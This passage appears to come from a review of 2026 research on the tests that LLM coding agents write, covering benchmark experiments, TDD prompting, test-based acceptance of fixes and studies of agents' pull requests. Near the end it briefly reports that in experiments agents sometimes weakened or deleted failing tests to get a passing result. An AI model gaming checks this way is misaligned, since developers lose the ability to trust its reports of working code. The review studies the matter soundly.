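In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu repeated the experiment with the newer model. On Zstd, Sol had produced a fully correct program in about 63% of runs at medium effort, at an average cost of $3.50. Astra did so in over 99% of runs, for about $1. Its tests were also more purposeful. When asked to use fuzzing, it generated structured inputs that reached different parts of the program and found non-trivial bugs. But the better tests could not make a measurable difference, because almost every program was correct under almost every instruction.

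Luu therefore moved to harder tasks. One was IMAP, the protocol that mail programs use to read messages on a server. It had been too hard for Sol in 40 runs per version. Luu ran Astra 80 times per version. The version without instructions again did well, and some of the others produced somewhat more correct programs at a higher cost.

The other task was to rebuild Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The agents could see one set of tests while they worked, and Luu graded them on both that set and a hidden one. An agent that fits its program to the visible tests will do worse on the hidden ones. After an average of about 14 rounds of work, no version passed every test. On this task, many testing techniques did better than no instruction. Test-driven development again did poorly, and its hidden scores were lower than one would expect from its visible scores.

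Luu leaves the cause open. If the many small tests that test-driven development produces were the cause, asking for ordinary tests in the built-in framework should have had the same effect, and it didn't.

The Pandoc results are the only ones in which testing instructions helped broadly, but they are also the least certain. Each version had only 25 runs, at a total cost of about $90,000. Luu warns that the 25 runs without instructions may have been unlucky, which would make everything else look good by comparison. Trivial changes in wording can also shift results, and each task is only one problem. Luu would want at least 100 times as many runs to answer these questions properly.

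Luu's account is good evidence that Astra uses testing techniques more sensibly than Sol did, since the same kinds of instruction led to visibly different tests. This improvement in testing can't be compared with the gain in coding, because Luu judged the tests by inspection and didn't score them. On Zstd, the programs improved so much that the tests hardly mattered.

### Agents' own tests when they fix issues

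*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison for bug fixes in existing projects. It starts from published runs of six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all with the mini-SWE-agent harness. The harness's standard prompt suggests testing special cases but does not require it.

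The models differ widely in how often they write tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one new test file in 83.6% of the tasks and fixed 74.4% of the issues. GPT-5.2 did so in only 2.4% of the tasks and fixed almost as many issues, 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 97.6% and fixed 63.4%. But stronger models may need tests less, so these figures can't show how much writing tests helps a given model.

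Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions for four models and ran all 500 tasks again. They asked two models that had written fewer tests to write at least one new test file, and told two that had written many to write none. The third column shows how often each model switched as requested.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks switched | Issues fixed, before and after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens |
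|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the four changes in issues fixed is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 is the clearest case. With the new prompt, it wrote tests in nearly every task, which cost more, but it fixed the same number of issues. It fixed 27 issues that it had missed before and missed 27 that it had fixed. Some of these results would probably have changed in any second run.

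The evidence on removing tests is less clear. Kimi and DeepSeek both fixed slightly fewer issues without tests. Together they gained 91 fixes and lost 113. The difference could be chance, but the intervals include a loss of about six points. However, removing tests halved the amount of text Kimi had to read.

The experiment also doesn't compare testing with no testing, because agents without test files of their own could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly. Many of the new files were barely tests in the sense used here. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements per task and only five assertions. A model that prints a result and reads it to check the code is acting as its own oracle. The study leaves open whether stronger assertions would have helped more.

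#### Writing the tests first

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) instructed a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B to use test-driven development on 100 of the Verified tasks. The agent fixed 31% of the issues with or without the instructions, but the share of existing tests that its changes broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94% with them, which the researchers call a paradox.

The rise depends largely on four tasks, which account for 683 of the 799 tests that failed under the test-first instructions. In each of the four, the agent's change broke every test. In two of them, which account for 251 failures, the agent without the instructions had produced no change and so couldn't break anything. The number of changes that broke at least one test was almost the same, 26 without the instructions and 25 with them. The experiment shows no sign that writing tests first helps, but it provides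 only weak evidence that doing so causes harm.

A third version of the prompt also listed the existing tests that a change was likely to affect. The share of broken tests fell to 1.82%, and 29% of issues were fixed. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this is evidence of a smaller share of broken tests, but not of more fixed issues or a smaller share of changes that break something. The gain also comes from the projects' existing tests, not from new ones.

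*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article in a Thoughtworks series on programming with AI, reports a smaller trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three newly invented tasks. On the medium-sized task, four test-driven solutions had mutation scores between 77.3% and 90.2%, compared with 84.2% and 89.6% for two ordinary ones. Test-driven runs used about three to eight and a half times as many tokens, though many of these were cheap rereadings of earlier text. One test-driven solution added a number of employees to a total in dollars, and its tests, though written first, enforced the fault by asserting the wrong total.

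#### Using tests to accept or reject a fix

An agent can also pass the tests it runs when its change is wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) compares the first test run that an agent passed with the hidden tests that decide the score, across 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the project file that also holds the hidden tests, and its change was correct only 72% of the time. When the agent had run only a script of its own, its change was correct 60% of the time, but this group was small, at about 45 runs (5%).

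Specialised test generators have a similar problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites an experiment with tests from e-Otter++, the generator that Ahmed and Shinnar also used. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts at a fix, 229 passed the generated tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 176 passed the generated tests and 58 of those failed the hidden ones. These are older models, and the hidden tests also have faults.

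False alarms also do damage. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), one agent builds web applications and another tests them. When Qwen3.5 was the tester, its wrong verdicts led the builder to repair features that already worked, which used up the allowed rounds of feedback before the builder reached the real defects.

Better use of the tests can help. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using extra computation on the 500 Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder-30B. Asking the agent to check its own fix repeatedly worked worst, fixing 36.8% of issues. The agent left its code unchanged in 78% to 85% of these checks. Independent new attempts fixed 44.2% of issues in fewer steps.

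The best method in the study runs each generated test twice, once with the agent's change and once without it. Tests that pass both times are considered weak and get no credit. The harness uses the results to decide whether to stop or try elsewhere. This method fixed 52.8% of the issues, compared with 46.8% for eight separate attempts, and needed less than half as many steps. It also steers the agent towards different files and different kinds of fix, so the tests alone don't explain the improvement.

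Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to write tests that better distinguish correct fixes from wrong ones. During training, the model produced a fix and a test for each issue. The harness made faulty variants of the fix and kept those that the benchmark's own tests rejected. It also kept wrong fixes from the model's other attempts. The model earned a reward for a correct fix and a smaller reward that increased with the number of wrong versions its test caught. It lost points if its test accepted a wrong fix or rejected a correct one.

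On 270 held-out issues, the model fixed 31.9% at the first attempt before training, 35.2% after imitating good runs, and 43.0% after training with rewards. On a fixed collection of correct and incorrect fixes, its tests rejected 87.4% of the incorrect ones, up from 73.0% before the training with rewards. Rewarding only correct fixes achieved about a third of the improvement in telling good fixes from bad, so rewarding the tests directly improved them. It is harder to tell how much the test reward contributed to the rise in issues fixed, because the reward for the fix was larger. The tests are still unreliable as a final check, since only 41.7% of the fixes they accepted from the same collection were correct, compared with 26.8% for the untrained model.

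## Tests that coding agents add to real projects

Researchers have also examined the tests that coding agents add to real projects, usually by comparing them with tests written by people. The agents' tests contain assertions at least as often and cover about as much code. However, none of these comparisons measures whether the tests find faults.

### How researchers identify agents' work

Coding agents leave traces on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex, for example, starts its branch names with `codex/`, and Claude Code adds a co-author line to its commits. Most of the studies use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests with such traces. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) reports that AIDev holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 projects, but no comparable group by people. One version does include 6,618 human pull requests, all from popular projects.

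A trace doesn't show how much of a change the agent wrote. Developers can also use an agent without leaving a trace, so the "human" groups include some work by agents, and nobody knows how much this distorts the comparisons.

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) collected their own data for *Testing with Coding Agents*, the largest comparison of pull requests. They examined 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. They classed 18,375 as agent-supported, using branch names, labels, and pull request and commit authors and co-authors. Every project had at least ten agent-supported pull requests and at least ten others, so the researchers could compare agents and people within the same project and adjust for the size of the change.

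The table gives their estimates for a typical project. An odds ratio divides the odds for agent-supported work by the odds for human work, so 1 means no difference. The rows on adding, modifying and deleting tests cover only pull requests that change both tests and other code.

| Measure | Human | Agent-supported | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request changes test code | 45.8% | 55.0% | 1.65 (1.46–1.88) |
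| Adds a test of the code it changes | 34.5% | 43.3% | 1.56 (1.42–1.72) |
| Modifies such a test | 26.4% | 21.7% | 0.76 (0.69–0.85) |
| Deletes such a test | 4.6% | 3.7% | 0.77 (0.66–0.91) |
| New test contains an oracle | 99.60% | 99.77% | 1.71 (1.29–2.26) |
| Modified test gains an assertion | 19.6% | 23.5% | 1.31 (1.09–1.57) |
| Share of new code lines that tests cover | 48.1% | 51.3% | 1.14 (0.90–1.45) |
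| Test-only pull requests: coverage of the classes that their tests run | 55.6% | 44.5% | 0.62 (0.44–0.87) |

Comparing agents and people within the same project gives a different result from pooling all pull requests. In the pooled data, agents and people changed test code almost equally often (60.1% and 59.4%), because developers use agents more in projects that test less. Most other studies pool their projects at least in part, so their results partly reflect which projects use agents more.

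Agents add new tests more often than people do, but update or remove old ones less often. If this continues, developers may do a growing share of the upkeep on old tests.

### Oracles and assertions

The odds ratio for oracles is 1.71, but the difference in a typical pull request is only 0.17 percentage points. Most pull requests add only tests with an oracle, while a few add many without one. Over the whole sample, 6.4% of the new tests in agent-supported pull requests have no oracle, compared with 10.6% in human ones. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers counted only checks written in the test itself, and people more often move checks into a separate helper method.

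An oracle here is any assertion, expected error or check that a mock (a stand-in for a real component) received a call, even if the expected value is wrong. For example, the model's test for Lang-14 would count as having an oracle, although its `assertFalse` check records the fault as correct behaviour.

In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) counted assertions in ten TypeScript projects from AIDev, chosen because agents had added many tests to them. Agents made 366 (16.4%) of the 2,232 commits that added tests. Their tests had a median of two assertions, while human tests of about the same length had one (12 lines for agents and 11 for humans). But the researchers counted a test as an agent's only if the agent had written every line of it in the project's latest release, so they missed tests that developers had deleted and counted tests that developers had edited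 as human. Milanese and colleagues compared tests of equal length in the Java study and found almost no difference in the number of assertions (2.39 for agents and 2.36 for humans).

More assertions don't necessarily make a test stronger. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a function that processes e-mail according to a rule. GPT-5.4 tested it on messages that the program had already seen. The test's three assertions checked that the function returned 0, that it made no further calls, and that both messages were still there. All three would pass if the function's entire body were replaced with `return 0`. *SWE Atlas* found this pattern repeatedly in the best models' failures.

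#### Assertion strength, unusual inputs and flaky tests

In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the strength of assertions as well as their number. They analysed 179,732 Python test files from agents' pull requests in AIDev and 24,941 from human pull requests, without running them. They counted an assertion as strong if it checked something specific, such as an exact value or error type, and weak if it checked only that a result existed or was true. By this measure, 88.1% of the human assertions were strong, compared with 85.4% in an equally large random sample of the agents' files.

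The researchers concede that this direct comparison is invalid because the program could not handle the plain `assert` statements that many Python projects use. It recognised assertions in only 7% of the human files and 16% of the agents' files.

They also found that agents tested more unusual inputs. Zero appeared in 27.7% of the agents' cases and 11.2% of the human ones, and `None` in 13.4% and 8.3% respectively. But the program detected only values written directly into a call, so it missed any that the test first stored in a variable. It found no negative numbers in either group. This is almost certainly an error, because the program searched for the single constant −1, whereas Python's parser stores −1 as a minus sign applied to 1.

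Finally, the researchers counted warning signs of flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Agents' files contained more of these signs, such as random numbers or access to files, at 0.41 per file compared with 0.30. Such code can be harmless, and the researchers planned to run a sample of suspicious tests 100 times each but report no results, so the study doesn't show that agents' tests are flakier.

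### Test smells

Test smells are patterns that researchers think make tests hard to understand or maintain. One is "assertion roulette", a group of assertions with no messages to show which one failed. The extra assertions that Yoshimoto and colleagues found may therefore improve an agent's score on a measure that rewards more assertions but worsen its score for test smells.

An earlier study, *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026), compared 6,582 agent-supported and 3,122 human pull requests from AIDev in four programming languages. A program counted ten kinds of smell before and after each pull request that changed tests. Some kinds showed statistically significant differences, but all the effects were negligible in size.

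The averages in that study can mislead because a few huge pull requests dominate them. One of the ten smells, the "unknown test", is a test with no assertion. Agent-supported pull requests added an average of 4.1 of these, compared with 1.9 for human ones, which seems to contradict the Java result on oracles. However, one agent-supported pull request added 7,624 of them, and without it the agents' average would be about 1.4.

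In the Java study, agent-supported pull requests added fewer smells than human ones when they introduced new tests, and more when they changed old ones. Neither difference remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither appears when the researchers compare individual tests. The two studies give no good evidence that agents' tests are harder or easier to maintain than human ones. They also don't show how well the tests catch faults, since a test with smells can still catch them.

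### Mocks

Mocks are often sensible. A test of a shop's checkout shouldn't charge a real credit card, so the programmer replaces the payment service with a mock that always reports success. But a mock can also replace the very code that the test should check. In this invented Python example, the shop should add 20% tax to a price:

```python
# shop.py
def add_tax(price):
    return price * 0.20        # fault: should be price * 1.20

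def checkout(price):
    return add_tax(price)

# the test
with patch("shop.add_tax", return_value=120):
    assert shop.checkout(100) == 120
```

The `patch` line replaces `add_tax` with a mock that returns 120 whatever the price, so the assertion compares 120 with a value the test itself supplied. The test passes on both the faulty code, which returns 20 without the mock, and the corrected code. It is therefore a weak test, even though it has an oracle and its assertion checks an exact value. Without the `patch` line, the same assertion would reveal the fault.

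In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 1,254,878 commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects that contained configuration files for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author line named one. They checked 500 of these commits by hand and found that all were correctly attributed. They counted a commit as adding a mock if it introduced a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" into a test file.

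Agents added a mock in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% of non-agent commits that changed tests, an odds ratio of about 1.6. The gap is smaller within projects. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for non-agents. The researchers call this a small effect (Cliff's delta 0.25, where 0 means no difference and 1 means every value in one group is higher than every value in the other). In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, and the effect was negligible (0.002).

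The Java study found no clear difference. The odds that a new test creates a mock were 0.85 times as high for agents, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.19. The studies differ in method as well as language. Milanese and colleagues compared individual tests of equal length, whereas Hora and Robbes compared whole commits without adjusting for size. A commit that adds more test code has more chances to include a mock, so agents' commits may have included mocks more often partly because they were larger.

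Neither study shows how many of the mocks do harm. In an example from Hora and Robbes, a test for the machine-learning tool MLflow replaces an evaluation function with a mock and checks that the program calls the mock once when the user leaves out an optional input. The test can't detect a wrong evaluation result, but it checks that the program accepts the missing input.

Project instructions might reduce mocking, but few mention it. Hora and Robbes found that about 102,000 of 112,000 Claude Code instruction files on GitHub mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks. One project forbids mocking anything except language models, yet two agent commits to it contained mocks that seemed to break the rule.

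### Coverage in real projects

Yoshimoto and colleagues conclude that agents' tests raise coverage about as much as human ones, or more, but their coverage figures are weak evidence for this. They could measure coverage in only three of their ten projects, with 59 agent commits in total. In the project with the largest difference, the average agent commit raised line coverage by 0.072 percentage points and the average human commit lowered it by 0.090. Tests can't lower coverage by themselves, so the fall probably comes from new code in the same commits.

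Milanese and colleagues ran the test suites before and after 3,619 Java pull requests in 95 projects. They found no significant difference between agents' pull requests and other pull requests in how much of the new code the tests covered, though the interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points worse for agents to 9 points better. When a pull request changed only tests, the agents' tests covered 11.1 points less of the classes they ran. Only 11 projects had test-only pull requests from both groups, so this result needs confirmation.

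Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, running the same code with and without the agent's tests. The agents' tests raised coverage of the changed lines by an average of 15.6 points in Java and 9.6 in Python. But only 23 of 64 Java pull requests and 136 of 605 Python ones gained any coverage.

Among the Java pull requests that didn't increase coverage, 42% had no room to do so because existing tests already covered every changed line. Only 8% of the Python pull requests without a gain had this excuse, while 75% added tests that ran none of the changed lines the existing tests had missed. The agent in XRepoTest similarly tested easier functions nearby. The pull request study had no human group, so its figures can't show whether people do better.

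### Why these results look better than the experiments

The experiments with faulty code measured whether tests fail when the program is wrong. The observational studies count assertions, mocks, smells and covered lines, but a test can have all of these and still enforce a fault. For example, these studies would have counted the tests that enforced planted faults in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas as tests with an oracle.

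Human review also removes some bad tests before researchers count them. The Java study includes only merged pull requests, and its results for the agent-supported group include any changes that developers made during review. Passing review also doesn't show that a test can detect faults. Engineers at Meta accepted most of the tests from the company's generator, but nobody has reported whether those tests later caught a real fault.

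Even a judgment of the whole pull request can depend on how it looks. Dautovi and Wu had a language model judge whether 1,454 pairs of agent and human pull requests contained evidence that somebody had checked the change. Agents did better than humans, contrary to what the researchers expected. Adjusting for size, links to bug reports and the presence of test changes reduced the lead by 34% to 60%. On the one measure that ignored the written description, the adjusted difference was no longer clear. The method is doubtful because the model's verdicts matched human labels in only 4% to 60% of cases.

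Most of the apparent conflicts with the experiments disappear once one looks at what each study measured:

- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote far more print statements than assertions when it fixed SWE-bench issues, yet over 90% of the agent-supported tests in the Java study have an oracle. The SWE-bench figure includes temporary files that an agent writes for its own use, which a project would be unlikely to merge.
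- Agents' coverage is similar to people's, yet models often miss faults. The experiments found the same combination, with nearly full coverage and wrong expected values.
- Agents may try `None` and zero more often than people do, yet ObligBench found large gaps in such inputs. It didn't compare models with people, so both results can be true.

The findings on how agents change existing tests come closest to conflicting. In experiments, agents sometimes weakened or deleted a failing test to get a passing result. In the Java projects, agent-supported pull requests deleted tests less often than human ones and more often added assertions to the tests they changed. But a rewritten assertion counts as an added one even if it checks less. Modified tests also lost their oracle entirely slightly more often in agent-supported pull requests (0.79% compared with 0.49%), with the losses concentrated in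 a few projects. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more than people do.

Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests ran only 19% of the Python lines that agents had added to error-handling blocks. ObligBench also found that models rarely test error-handling code.

### Change over time

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) provides the only month-by-month figures on agents' pull requests. It covers 33,596 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. It was about 30% for the first quarter as a whole and 36% for the second.

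Part of the rise comes from a change in which agents developers used. Devin made all the pull requests in the January sample, while Codex made 69% of those in July. But the share of Codex's pull requests with tests also rose, from 31% in May to 58% in July, while Devin's stayed near a third. These figures measure how often agents changed tests, not whether the tests improved.

Other data on change over time also measure how much developers use AI for testing. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) found that, between December 2022 and March 2026, a growing share of the code comments in which developers mention AI were about testing. Hora and Robbes found that agents made 17% of the test commits in projects created in 2025, compared with 7% across all the projects they studied.

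The only comparison by model version comes from a controlled experiment. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), coding tools built the same note-taking application with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and later with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper reports substantially better tests with the newer model. But the tools had also changed, and one small application is weak evidence about established projects.

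The observational evidence therefore cannot show whether agents' tests have improved. The Java data could be compared by quarter, but Milanese and colleagues combine all 16 months into single estimates, and 40% of their agent-supported pull requests come from the last two months. Even quarterly results on these measures would not show how well the tests detect faults. Milanese's and Yoshimoto's teams both propose mutation testing of such tests as a next step.
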